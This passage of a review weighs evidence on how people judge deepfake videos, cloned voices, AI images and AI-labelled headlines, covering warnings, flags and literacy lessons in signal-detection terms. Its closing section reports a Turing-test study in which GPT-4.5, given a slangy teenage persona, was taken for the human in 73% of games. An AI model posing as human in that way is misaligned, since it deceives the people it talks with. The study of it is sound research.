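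Yet the same warning made people much less sure that Carter was guilty. Their ratings fell from 2.14 to 0.73 after the fake and from 2.18 to 1.49 after the genuine recording. They discounted the confession without calling it a deepfake, as some of Romney's viewers apparently did. Counting only verdicts of "fake" would miss this loss of trust. The fall was twice as large for the fake, which might reflect better judgment, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in groups this small. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings altogether.

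Misplaced suspicion can do considerable harm. Ternovski and colleagues cite the case of a Pennsylvania woman whom police accused of deepfaking a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", but forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation.

Genuine footage has not become easier to recognize since then. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed people 18 real clips and 18 from newer video generators, including Google's Veo 3. Viewers recognized 64% of the real clips and took the other 36% for AI. They caught 79% of the clips that AI had animated from a still image but only 43% of those it had made from a written description. On average they caught 57% of the AI clips, so they answered "AI" slightly less than half the time. These percentages don't support the paper's claim that viewers were consistently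 biased towards assuming that footage is synthetic. They give a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about 0.1, so the high false-positive rate comes from viewers' difficulty in telling the clips apart, not from an unusual readiness to say "fake".

### Telling viewers that one of five clips is fake

Lewis and colleagues gave some participants a more informative warning, telling them beforehand that at least one of the five clips they would see was a deepfake. All 1,093 participants, who were UK residents, first watched a one-minute interview with Tom Cruise so that they knew his face and manner. They then watched five short clips of him. One group saw only genuine clips. For two other groups, the fourth clip was a well-made deepfake by the visual-effects artist Chris Ume, and one of these groups received the warning.

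The researchers asked the two unwarned groups only whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. Of those who had seen the deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% of those who had seen only genuine clips. Given the margin of error, the deepfake could still have raised the figure by up to about five points. But people were mostly reacting to something other than the deepfake. Both groups most often picked out the second clip, which was genuine, although the deepfake came next among those who had seen it.

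When every clip was genuine, 41% of people who already knew about deepfakes reported something odd, compared with 27% of those who didn't. Including a deepfake did not significantly increase reports among people who already knew about them. Prior knowledge was therefore associated with more suspicion, but there was no clear evidence that it improved detection.

In the warned group, 21.6% of viewers picked only the deepfake. Choosing one clip at random would succeed 20% of the time, but this is an unfair baseline for judging the warning because 45% of the viewers chose more than one clip and so could not have counted as correct. The paper's figure shows the breakdown of choices.

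| Choice after the warning | Share of viewers |
|---|---|
| The deepfake only | 21.6% |
| One genuine clip only | about 33% |
| More than one clip | 45% |

Among people who picked a single clip, 39.3% picked the deepfake, nearly twice the rate expected from guessing. With about 200 people, that is very unlikely to be luck. The result corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7, close to what Barrington's listeners achieved with cloned voices. The scoring was also strict, since someone who judged each clip separately with 74% accuracy would get all five right only 21.6% of the time.

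The 78.4% of viewers who did not pick the deepfake alone must each have accused at least one genuine clip. (One passage in the paper gives this figure as "nearly half", which seems to refer only to those who chose several clips.) The false-positive rate was therefore at least 20%. The task partly explains this rate, because viewers who saw no difference among the clips still had to choose one, and would be wrong four times out of five. The wording "at least one" also encouraged people to choose more.

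Lewis and colleagues suggest that the warning made viewers more sceptical of genuine videos. They may be right, but their experiment can't show it, because unwarned viewers said whether anything had seemed odd, while warned viewers said which clips were fake, and these answers can't be compared directly. Testing the idea would require a group asked to pick out any fakes without being told that there was one. A warned group that saw only genuine clips would also help.

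The scoring may also explain why the age pattern reversed when viewers were warned. Without a warning, younger people were more likely to find something odd. With a warning, older people were more likely to select only the deepfake, by about three percentage points per decade of age. A viewer who selected both the deepfake and a genuine clip scored the same as one who missed the deepfake, so older viewers may have been better at spotting it or may only have been less suspicious.

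### When a warning makes a verdict more reliable

Lewis and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out when a warning helps. In their model, *b* is the viewer's own starting belief about how likely a clip is to be fake. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds that a "fake" verdict is right = (*H*/*F*) × *b*/(1 − *b*)

If a warning changes only *H* and *F*, it makes a "fake" verdict more reliable exactly when it raises hits by a larger factor than false positives. Suppose 10% of clips are fake, and viewers catch 50% of the fakes and reject 10% of the genuine clips. About 36% of their "fake" verdicts are right. If a warning raises hits to 75% but doubles false positives to 20%, only 29% are right. If false positives rise only to 12%, 41% are right. A different share of fakes would change all three percentages but not their order.

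When people can't tell the clips apart, *H* equals *F*, and their verdict leaves the odds the same as before they watched. This was nearly the case in Study 1 of Ternovski and colleagues, where even confident viewers had no reason to trust their judgment.

In this model, warnings can increase false positives in two ways. A platform may flag a genuine clip by mistake, or flags on some clips may make people doubt clips that have none. The model also explains why Lewis and colleagues conclude that a warning's success may depend on trust in whoever issues it. If viewers are poor judges of clips, they have to get most of the useful information from the flag.

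The formula leaves out the clips that people accept. A lower threshold makes "genuine" verdicts more reliable even if sensitivity stays the same. When 1% of clips are fake, the warning reduces the share of accepted clips that are fake from 0.8% to 0.6% for the hypothetical viewers with a d′ of 1 in the first section.

A warning can also change the starting belief, *b*. Viewers who are told that at least one of five clips is fake should have a *b* of at least 20%. Viewers who are told that deepfakes exist should change *b* very little if they already knew. If they didn't, how much they should change it depends on how common fakes actually are.

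### Flagging the clip itself

The Bristol experiments tested the most specific warning, a message shown before the clip that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Clark and Lewandowsky also attached this message to genuine clips, which allows a comparison between true and false flags. Their third experiment used a new scene in which a vegan influencer called Amelia Palmer, played by an actress, confessed to her followers that someone had seen her eating a burger. An AI system generated the fake version from a three-minute video of the actress telling an unrelated story.

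Viewers' average belief that the clip was a deepfake, from −3 to 3, changed as follows.

| | Fake clip | Genuine clip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe confession, no warning | 0.27 | 0.33 | −0.06 |
| Bribe confession, flagged as fake | 1.88 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Burger confession, no warning | −0.35 | −0.60 | 0.25 |
| Burger confession, flagged as fake | 0.76 | −0.39 | 1.15 |

(The −0.35 follows from the paper's test statistics.)

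Unwarned viewers could hardly tell the fakes from the genuine clips, but flagged viewers believed the flag far more readily when it was true. In the two experiments, flags raised suspicion of the fakes by 1.6 and 1.1 points, and of the genuine clips by 0.6 and 0.2. One would expect this if flags led people to inspect the clips and notice signs of fakery. Clark and Lewandowsky don't make this point, since the difference between true and false flags fell short of significance in each experiment (p = 0.145 and p = 0.053). When the two experiments are pooled and only flagged and unflagged clips are compared, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This calculation is rough and was made after the fact, but it is some of the better evidence that a warning can improve detection.

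The reasons people gave fit this reading. Among those who accepted that a flagged fake was fake, 62% to 80%, depending on the experiment, mentioned something about the video itself, such as a visual defect. Only 20% to 43% mentioned the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky take this as a sign that people did not trust the warning, but people could equally have used it as a hint about where to look.

People who look for flaws do not necessarily find them. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that whether a video was AI-generated had no significant effect on how viewers' eyes moved. The researchers suggest that gaze depends on what viewers expect, because people who suspect a fake look for anomalies to confirm it. But if expectation alone explained the Bristol results, the genuine clips should have attracted as much extra suspicion as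 the fakes.

In the bribery case, falsely flagging the video still lowered the average rating of Carter's guilt from 2.18 to 1.29, although the confession was genuine within the story. A politician who falsely calls a recording fake would hope for the same effect. In the burger case, the false flag lowered the rating from 2.00 to 1.56, a drop that could be due to chance.

Flags can have even less effect than this. In *Deepfakes* (2024), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, 163 people judged 16 silent celebrity clips, half of them fake. For some participants, four of the eight fakes carried a notice saying that independent fact-checkers had discredited them. If these participants had believed the notices, they would have identified nearly two more fakes. The actual gain was 0.17, from 4.18 to 4.35 out of 8, which is indistinguishable from zero. The notices also didn't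 make people doubt the genuine clips or trust the unmarked fakes, so participants seem to have mostly ignored them.

### Accepting the warning and still believing the confession

Clark and Lewandowsky mainly wanted to know whether a fake still influences people who know it is fake. In their first experiment, 75 people saw the fake bribe confession with a flag. Another 100 saw a control version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. The flagged group rated Carter's guilt at 0.87, close to "maybe yes", and the control group rated it at −0.40.

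Fifty-two of the 75 agreed that the video was a deepfake. Their average rating of Carter's guilt was also 0.87, so accepting the warning made no visible difference. Of these 52 people, 28 cited the confession as their reason for thinking him guilty. In the second experiment, the 47 people who received either kind of warning and believed the clip was fake still rated Carter's guilt at 0.43, compared with −0.29 in the control group. In the burger case, 15 of the 30 who accepted the flag still relied on the confession.

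Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. People often go on using information after learning it is false, perhaps because without it their account of what happened would be incomplete. But the experiments can't fully separate this effect from more reasonable behaviour. The researchers counted anyone who answered "maybe", "probably" or "definitely" as believing the clip was a deepfake, and someone who thinks a confession may be fake can consistently think the man may be guilty. Also, "deepfake" describes how a video was made, not whether its content is true.

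Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting adds another doubt. Participants had to judge an invented official from a fake video within an invented story. They had no facts outside the video, so some may have treated the confession as part of the plot. Their written answers showed no sign of this confusion, but people don't always know when they are confused about a task.

Follow-up experiments removed some of these difficulties. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, recruited 1,250 people in Britain for each of two experiments. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfaked witness name a local politician as the driver. The warning now stated that "the content is likely to be false". It made people rate the video as more likely to be fake and the politician as less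 likely to be guilty, but they still thought him more likely to be guilty than people who had never seen the video did. "Likely" leaves room for some belief, so part of this influence may be reasonable, but a misunderstanding of the word "deepfake" can no longer explain it.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the negative introduction together removed only about half of the video's effect. In the first experiment, participants found the witness more believable and less likely to be a deepfake with an Indian accent than with a British one. Spearing and colleagues suspect that British listeners notice flaws more easily in a familiar accent. Kirk's explanation for Dundonian voices, that people don't expect machines to speak that way, would also fit. Neither experiment included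 a genuine video, so they show how much a correct warning reduces a deepfake's influence, but not how a mistaken warning would affect trust in a genuine video.

The effect may also occur with real people. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that in research by Michael Hameleers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam, fact-checks did not fully undo the damage deepfakes did to politicians' reputations.

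### Remembering which clips were fake

Viewers also have to remember a flag after they have seen it. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed 204 people 51 short clips of Joe Biden, 27 of which the team had made with early deepfake software and a voice-changing app. Every clip had a correct label under it, either "actual video" or "Deepfake". After a series of questionnaires, participants read the statements from the clips and tried to recall how each clip had been labelled.

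People remembered the labels well, with an average d′ of 2.84, but they misremembered 15.8% of the genuine clips as deepfakes and only 6.2% of the deepfakes as genuine. When they forgot a label, they leaned towards "fake", with a c of about −0.3.

One explanation for the lean towards "fake" is that watching so many fakes left participants suspicious. Another, which Tenhundfeld and colleagues raise, is that some of the fake statements were absurd, such as one in which Biden favoured giving the White House a more politically correct name. A person who had forgotten the label could correctly guess that this was fake, but would also mistake any genuine statement that sounded strange for a fake. Participants who found the fake statements more believable did worse overall. Since nobody sorted the statements without having seen labels, it is impossible to tell how much of the good performance came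 from the labels and how much from plausibility, or whether the labels caused the lean.

The second half of the paper's title is doubtful too. People who disliked Biden remembered more of the deepfakes as deepfakes, but they were no better at remembering the genuine clips, and their overall sensitivity was not significantly higher. Their tendency to err toward one answer did vary significantly with their opinion of Biden, so his critics may have been more willing to answer "fake" rather than better at remembering which clips were fake.

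## Lessons in spotting fake images

A general warning tells people to be on their guard but not what to look for. A lesson can also show them the flaws that AI leaves in a picture, so it is more likely to raise sensitivity (d′) as well as suspicion. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) provides the best evidence that lessons can do this. It tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans and repeated the experiment with 600 more.

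### Five short lessons

Three of the lessons taught the same five kinds of error: distorted anatomy such as merged fingers, a glossy and too-perfect look, objects or lettering that make no sense, impossible shadows and reflections, and scenes that are culturally or historically unlikely. One group read a short description of each. Another read the same descriptions beside AI images, each with a sentence pointing out the error, such as a reflection that shows a man's toothbrush in the wrong hand. A third group played a game with the same images and descriptions, earning points for clicking on each error within 30 seconds.

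The other two lessons left the errors out. In one, people judged five genuine photos and five fakes and learned after each whether they were right. The other was a paragraph on how image generators learn from millions of pictures. A control group had no lesson.

Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them fake. Participants knew that any image might be AI-made, so even the control group was primed. After the researchers removed careless participants, 1,112 remained in the main study and 561 in the replication. Each cell below gives the main study first and the replication second.

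| Lesson | Fakes caught | Genuine photos rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% / 68% | 16% / 17% | 1.28 / 1.45 | 0.35 / 0.24 |
| Written tips | 69% / 80% | 17% / 22% | 1.44 / 1.59 | 0.23 / −0.04 |
| Tips with pictures | 74% / 81% | 20% / 17% | 1.49 / 1.84 | 0.09 / 0.04 |
| Game | 66% / 78% | 19% / 25% | 1.30 / 1.43 | 0.24 / −0.05 |
| Practice with feedback | 60% / 69% | 16% / 15% | 1.26 / 1.54 | 0.38 / 0.27 |
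| How generators work | 64% / 72% | 16% / 20% | 1.37 / 1.43 | 0.31 / 0.14 |

(The last two columns follow from the average percentages, so they are approximate.)

Tips with pictures raised the hit rate by about 13 percentage points in both samples, and written tips raised it by 7.5 points in one and 11 in the other. The game had a significant effect on hits only in the replication, where it also made people reject significantly more genuine photos. Feedback and the explanation of generators had no significant effect on hits in either sample.

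### How much of the gain is skill?

Tips with pictures made people better at telling fake images from genuine ones, but also more willing to call an image fake. In the main study, the share of genuine images called fake rose from 16% to 20%. If people had only become more willing to say "fake", that rise would have come with them catching 67% of the fakes. They caught 74%, so more than half of the extra fakes caught reflect better skill. In the replication, the share of genuine images called fake hardly rose. By a rough calculation, a gain in skill this large across the two samples is very unlikely to be chance.

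Written tips seem to have had a smaller effect on sensitivity. The game used the same pictures and tips but had no effect on it, and its players only became more suspicious. Perhaps searching for errors in pictures that all contain one teaches people to expect errors everywhere.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons left trust in real images intact, but their results don't establish this. They tested whether each lesson changed accuracy on genuine photos by less than five percentage points in either direction. In the main study, the result was "undecided" for every lesson, and they counted this as support for their conclusion. For tips with pictures, the interval ranged from a one-point drop in the share of genuine photos rejected to a nine-point rise.

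In one of their robustness checks, which kept images that participants had seen before, tips with pictures did significantly increase false positives. But the test statistics in that check are about four times as large as in the main analysis, as would happen if the calculation had counted every participant twice. Double counting would make the interval too narrow, so this result is doubtful as well. The lesson may have lowered trust by a few points or not at all.

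The main benefit of tips with pictures was that people missed fewer fakes. Although sensitivity improved, a "fake" verdict did not become much more reliable. With the tips, *H*/*F*, the factor by which such a verdict raises the odds that an image is fake, went from 3.8 to 3.7 in the main study and from 4.1 to 4.8 in the replication.

The choice of genuine photos affected how often people rejected them more than any lesson did. Geissler and colleagues used two sets of five genuine photos, and people who had no lesson rejected 22% of one set and 10% of the other. Most of the genuine photos showed everyday scenes, such as boys on a beach or women signing papers. The fakes included Donald Trump's arrest, the Pentagon in flames, and election workers wrecking voting machines. The tip about unlikely scenes, which the picture lesson illustrated with the Pope in a puffer jacket, would have worked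 well with these images. It could do more harm with news photographs, because newspapers print pictures of real but unlikely events.

Two weeks later, 764 participants in the main study judged a new set of images. Those who had seen tips with pictures caught 68% of the fakes and the control group caught 64%, a difference that was no longer significant. In the replication, the tips group caught 78% and the control group 69%, which was still a significant difference, but the tips group also rejected more of the genuine photos (24% compared with 21%). The formulas suggest that a little under half of the original gain in d′ remained in each sample, though estimates this small are very uncertain.

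### An earlier experiment with nearly the same result

Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*. Their 280 participants each judged 20 faces, drawn at random from 50 photographs and 50 images generated by StyleGAN2. Before the test, one group looked at 20 labelled fakes. Two other groups studied ten "tell-tale" signs, such as mismatched earrings or warped people in the background, each with two example images. One of these two groups also saw a list of the signs under every face they judged. The control group ranked greeting messages as a filler task.

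| Preparation | Fakes caught | Genuine faces rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | 52% | 32% | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Labelled fakes | 62% | 40% | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Advice | 62% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Advice with reminders | 69% | 40% | 0.76 | −0.12 |

In Bray and colleagues' study, seeing labelled fakes did almost nothing except lower people's threshold for calling an image fake. Advice raised both hits and d′ (the ability to tell fake from real), but overall accuracy rose only from about 60% to 64%. The four groups did not differ significantly, so Bray and colleagues report that none of their interventions significantly improved accuracy. The crude deepfake that Groh and colleagues showed before political speeches had much the same effect as the labelled fakes, and Mai and colleagues found that examples of cloned speech hardly helped listeners either.

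The two experiments' results are much more similar than their conclusions suggest. Geissler and colleagues emphasise the gain in accuracy on fake images, which was 13 points in their main study. Bray's advice with reminders produced a larger gain on fakes, of 17 points. Bray and colleagues emphasise overall accuracy, which rose by about 4.5 points with either form of advice. If Geissler's test had contained equal numbers of real and fake images, tips with pictures would have raised overall accuracy by 4.5 points in the main study and 6 in the replication.

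Sample size explains much of the remaining disagreement. Bray's groups had 61 to 82 members each, enough to detect a moderate effect but too few for a small one. Combining the two advice groups and comparing them with the control group gives a p-value of about 0.03. That comparison was made after the fact, so it is only suggestive, but the experiment is poor evidence that advice doesn't work.

The two studies do differ in how well people did without help. Geissler's control group had a d′ of 1.28, more than twice that of Bray's. Bray's fakes came from StyleGAN2, which is older than DALL-E 3 and the other generators in Geissler's test, so newer generators do not always produce images that are harder to detect. A tightly cropped portrait shows few hands, signs or shadows, so there are fewer places for errors to appear. Bray's generator was also trained on the photo collection that supplied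 the real faces.

Feedback and practice can't explain the better results in Geissler's study, because the two lessons that worked best included neither. Which signs a lesson teaches may matter more. Bray's participants most often cited accessories that didn't make sense, but they did so almost as often for real faces as for fake ones. They cited strange clothing fabric and mismatched earrings less often, and the faces were usually fake when they did. A shorter list of only the reliable signs might have helped more.

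Bray and colleagues also explain why an apparently encouraging earlier study by Nightingale and Farid is hard to interpret. Accuracy was 48% among people without training and 59% among people who had a tutorial and feedback. Nightingale and Farid ran these as separate experiments without randomly assigning people to them, so the groups may have differed from the start. They had also removed faces with obvious flaws from the test, although the tutorial taught people to look for flaws.

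### Instruction or a bare warning?

*A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes* (Huang and Hu, 2025) directly compared warnings with tips on spotting deepfakes in an online experiment. US residents received one or both, as text, an infographic or a video. The tips improved detection and made people more confident in their own ability. This fits Geissler's results, where the intervention most like a general warning, an explanation of how generators work, had little effect. The explanation covered AI's ability to imitate real people and places, but not how to recognise the results.

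Bray and colleagues describe a similar failure in a video experiment by Köbis and colleagues. Some participants read more than 400 words about the dangers of deepfakes, but their accuracy did not improve. Participants answered "authentic" 67% of the time, although the researchers had told them that half the videos were fake. As with Kirk's warning about AI voices, people who were already looking for fakes were no better at spotting them after being told that fakes are dangerous.

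Liu and Ho (2026), in *Information priming for resilience*, compared two ways of teaching students about deepfakes. They tested 28 students, then divided them into three groups. One read an introduction to deepfakes with strategies for detecting them ("conceptual" priming), one watched a video introduction ("perceptual" priming), and a control group read a news article about the technology. All three groups then judged news articles, images and multimedia clips, two fake and two genuine of each.

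Liu and Ho conclude that the video was more effective, especially for multimedia. They report response times and quotations from students, but no hit rates or false-positive rates for the three groups. Students took an average of 11.4 seconds on fake photos in the first test and 7.2 in the second, but people usually speed up when they repeat a task, and a quick answer can be wrong. With about nine students in each group, even accuracy figures would have been weak evidence. The quotations do show some of what students retained. One who had read the strategies remembered to use fact-checking tools, and another remembered to check who had uploaded the item.

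### Feedback on the same videos

Ten practice images may be too few for feedback to work. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged 40 videos, half of them fake, and learned the answer after each. They judged the same 40 again in a new order, then repeated the whole procedure with 40 videos from another collection.

| | Fakes caught | Genuine videos rejected | d′ | c |
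|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collection, first viewing | 51% | 24% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| First collection, second viewing | 61% | 25% | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Second collection, first viewing | 47% | 28% | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Second collection, second viewing | 61% | 25% | 0.96 | 0.19 |

Hashmi and colleagues note that their participants may have become better at telling the videos apart, readier to say "fake", or both. The averages suggest both. But participants had already been told the answer for every video, so the gain in d′ may come partly or wholly from memory. The gain is also small for people who had been given the answers. On the second viewing of the first collection, participants corrected 44% of their mistakes but got 18% of their earlier correct answers wrong.

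A better test of learning is whether feedback on one set of videos helps people judge another. Participants had judged the first set twice before they saw the second, yet their d′ on the second set was lower than it had been at the start. The second set may have been harder, and participants may have been tired by then. Still, these results give no sign that feedback taught them anything they could use on unfamiliar videos.

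### Which genuine videos people reject

A lesson about AI flaws cannot prevent every false positive, because people also reject genuine footage for reasons that have little to do with AI. Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, recorded the brain activity and eye movements of viewers who did not know that the study was about deepfakes. After each silent clip, 24 viewers said whether it showed the person they had been introduced to. (The paper uses "false positive" for a fake that viewers accepted, the reverse of the usage here.)

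Viewers rejected 28% of the genuine clips of three unnamed people whom they had seen only in a short introductory video, compared with just under 10% for well-known celebrities. The most likely reason is that unfamiliar faces are hard to recognise in new footage, so viewers decided that genuine clips showed someone else. The same could happen with a video of a local official or a witness whom the public has seen only once or twice. Checking the hands and shadows would not help viewers confirm who is in the video.

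Looking harder did not help viewers tell fake clips from genuine ones either. They spent longer looking at clips they rejected than at clips they accepted, whether the clips were fake or genuine. Close inspection may have given them more reasons for doubt, or they may have inspected a clip more closely because they already doubted it.

Visible flaws reduce trust even without a lesson, and a lesson that treats them as signs of AI could further reduce trust in genuine footage from a cheap phone or a bad connection. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026), people watched an actor give a talk about viruses. Some saw the original recording, and others saw it with a faint, drifting copy of the picture laid over it. The overlay involved no AI, but it made the talk less credible.

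### When the flaws disappear

Geissler and colleagues collected their test images in 2024, and some of the fakes had circulated in 2023, so the gains apply to the errors that image generators made at that time. The researchers accept that surface flaws are diminishing, but argue that careful visual analysis will remain useful and that propagandists often use cheaper, lower-quality tools.

Their results give only limited support to the second argument. Half of the fakes in their test had gone viral, and people spotted these more easily even without a lesson. Written tips raised the hit rate by 11 points for the non-viral fakes but by only 5 for the viral ones. Tips with pictures raised it by 15 points for the non-viral fakes and 11 for the viral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The lessons seem to have helped less with the fakes that had spread, perhaps because people already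 knew the stories behind some of them.

Evidence from newer generators is less encouraging. Viewers tested by Sarfraz and colleagues could barely tell real clips from those generated from a written description, with a d′ of only about 0.2. Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025), in *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos*, also found that 1,361 people in Switzerland struggled to identify high-quality deepfakes from the visual features of ten-second clips. Both studies used video, which is harder to fake than a still image in one respect, because it has to stay consistent from one frame to the next.

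If fakes came to look exactly like photographs, a lesson about flaws could no longer raise d′, but it could still lower the threshold for calling an image fake. At the false-positive rates in Geissler's main study, people who had seen tips with pictures would reject 20% of all images, real or fake, compared with 16% for people without a lesson. People who had taken the lesson might also treat normal hands and readable signs as proof that a picture is real, just as some listeners trusted a cloned voice because they heard breathing in it.

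Advice on tracing where a picture came from would stay useful for longer. Geissler and colleagues left out methods such as reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online, because these methods take time and people must repeat them for every suspicious image. Such a search can expose an old photograph with a false caption or lead to a news agency's original. It helps much less with a picture that appeared an hour ago, because a new photograph and a new fake may both have no earlier copies.

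## Written text: labels, warnings and the rejection of human authors

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, reports that people identified AI-generated voices more successfully than images, and images more successfully than text. Text has no hands, shadows or lip movements to inspect, and readers who find few clues in the words have to rely more on their expectations or on a label.

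Much of the research on labels and warnings for text measures whether people believe a headline, not whether they think AI wrote it. A headline can be true even if AI wrote it, and people write many false ones. In these experiments, doubting a true headline is the equivalent of a false positive.

### "AI-generated" labels on headlines

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 16 headlines, half of them true, to 1,976 Americans. Each headline came in two versions, the human-written original and one that ChatGPT produced from the same article. Half the participants rated the headlines' accuracy from 1 to 6, and the other half rated how likely they would be to share them. Some groups saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on AI headlines only, and one group also saw it on half of the human-written ones.

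Correctly labeling AI headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points. It also lowered willingness to share them by 0.12 points, though that drop could be due to chance. The drops were about the same for true and false headlines. Mistakenly labeling human-written headlines as AI-generated lowered their combined accuracy and sharing ratings by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison group.

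These effects are small. Without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones. In another group, labelling the false headlines as false lowered their ratings by 0.56 points. In the percentages Altay and Gilardi use, the AI label lowered a headline's rating by 2.66 points and the "false" label lowered it by 9.33.

The AI label made participants more willing to doubt a headline but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. Participants who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, and the label roughly cancelled that advantage.

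Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment, with 3,003 people in the US and Britain, to find out what readers thought the label meant. One group saw it without an explanation. Others first read one of three definitions: that AI had only polished the style, that it had written a first draft, or that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The unexplained label lowered ratings about as much as the label defined as meaning AI had done everything. Under the other two definitions, the label had no measurable effect. When the researchers asked directly, people agreed most strongly that the label meant AI had written the whole article. Major news organisations mostly use AI under closer supervision than that, so an unexplained label would often mislead readers.

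In both experiments, the labels had no measurable effect on how people rated unlabelled headlines or how much they trusted the news. Labels may matter less for arguments than for facts, perhaps because readers can weigh an argument without knowing who made it but have to take a headline's facts on trust. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which policy messages shifted the opinions of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 percentage points on average. Naming an AI or a human expert as the author made no difference, although most participants believed the labels.

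### A general warning against tags on single headlines

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, compared a general warning with tags on particular headlines. The May 2017 experiment did not involve AI, but it measured belief in true headlines as well as false ones. A small group of the 2,994 American participants saw no headlines beforehand. The rest saw six false headlines and three true ones about politics and rated their accuracy from 1 to 4. Some first read a message, modelled on one from Facebook, warning about misleading articles and advising how to spot them. For some, four of the six false headlines carried a tag saying that two fact-checking sites disputed them or had rated them false.

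| Change in perceived accuracy | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tags on false headlines | −0.24 | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| "Rated false" tags on false headlines | −0.34 | +0.03 (could be chance) |

(For the two kinds of tag, the middle column covers only the headlines that carried one.)

The general warning lowered belief in true headlines at least as much as in false ones. The difference between −0.08 and −0.12 is not statistically significant, so the warning seems to have made people more skeptical of headlines in general without making them better at telling true from false, much like the video warnings that Ternovski and colleagues tested. The true headlines reported events such as Neil Gorsuch's confirmation to the Supreme Court, which had been major news a month earlier. Belief in less familiar true stories could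 fall further.

The tags worked better than the general warning. Without a warning or a tag, 29% of answers rated a false headline as at least somewhat accurate, compared with 19% with a "Disputed" tag and 16% with a "Rated false" tag. Adding the general warning to the tags did not make them more effective. The tags did not measurably increase belief in untagged false headlines, but the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a small increase.

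The regressions suggest that tags may also limit the damage from a general warning. The warning lowered belief in true headlines by 0.12 points among people who saw no tags, by only 0.03 among those who saw "Disputed" tags, and not at all among those who saw "Rated false" tags. Only the difference between the "Rated false" and untagged groups was statistically significant. Perhaps readers who could see which stories had been flagged had less reason to doubt the others.

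All the tags in this experiment were correct, which helps explain why they did no harm. A tag's effect also depends on how much readers trust whoever issues it. A research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2024) reports that fact-checkers' labels reduced belief in labelled false posts by nearly 28% overall, but by nearly 13% among people with less trust in fact-checkers.

Clayton and colleagues used ratings of belief, not signal detection measures. Later researchers have applied signal detection measures to "inoculation", in which games or short videos teach people the techniques of misinformation before they encounter it. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable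 news, without making them more inclined to reject news in general.

An earlier re-analysis of far fewer studies had found the opposite, that inoculation games mostly made people answer "false" more often. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls the newer result a direct rebuttal. The question is still open because another team, which pooled 30 experiments on inoculation and similar methods, also found that people became more willing to call news false but no better at telling it from true news. Even if Simchon and colleagues are right, their result applies to lessons, not to warnings alone. It would fit the experiments on fake images, where people learned something from pictures of typical errors but not from being told what AI can do.

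### When a machine beats a real person

A Turing test asks people to identify the machine rather than judge whether a statement is true. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 games with 126 students and 158 online workers. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with two partners at once for up to five minutes. The judge knew that one was a person and the other a machine and had to say which was the person, so a judge who chose the machine also rejected a real person.

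| Machine | Share of games in which the judge rejected the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions for the model to write like a shy 19-year-old who spends a lot of time online. The model was to use some slang, leave out full stops and apostrophes, keep most replies under five words and not pretend to know much.

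Judges distinguished GPT-4.5 from a person correctly only 27% of the time, when they would have been right half the time if they had noticed no difference. This corresponds to a d′ of about −0.9. Sensitivity can be negative when people notice a real difference but interpret it backwards. In Levine's account, the signs people use to spot lies are useless, but here the signs were misleading because the instructions gave the machine the ones that judges associated with people.

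The reasons judges gave support this reading. Judges most often cited a partner's writing style (27% of games), such as a typo, or the way the conversation went (23%). Many had only a feeling. Some who picked ELIZA as the human thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic. Judges were most accurate when they cited how a partner handled questions, or something the partner didn't know that an AI should have known. They also did well when they said something bizarre to see how the partner would react, or typed commands that often make a chatbot drop its role, but few tried either, and in most games judges made small talk.

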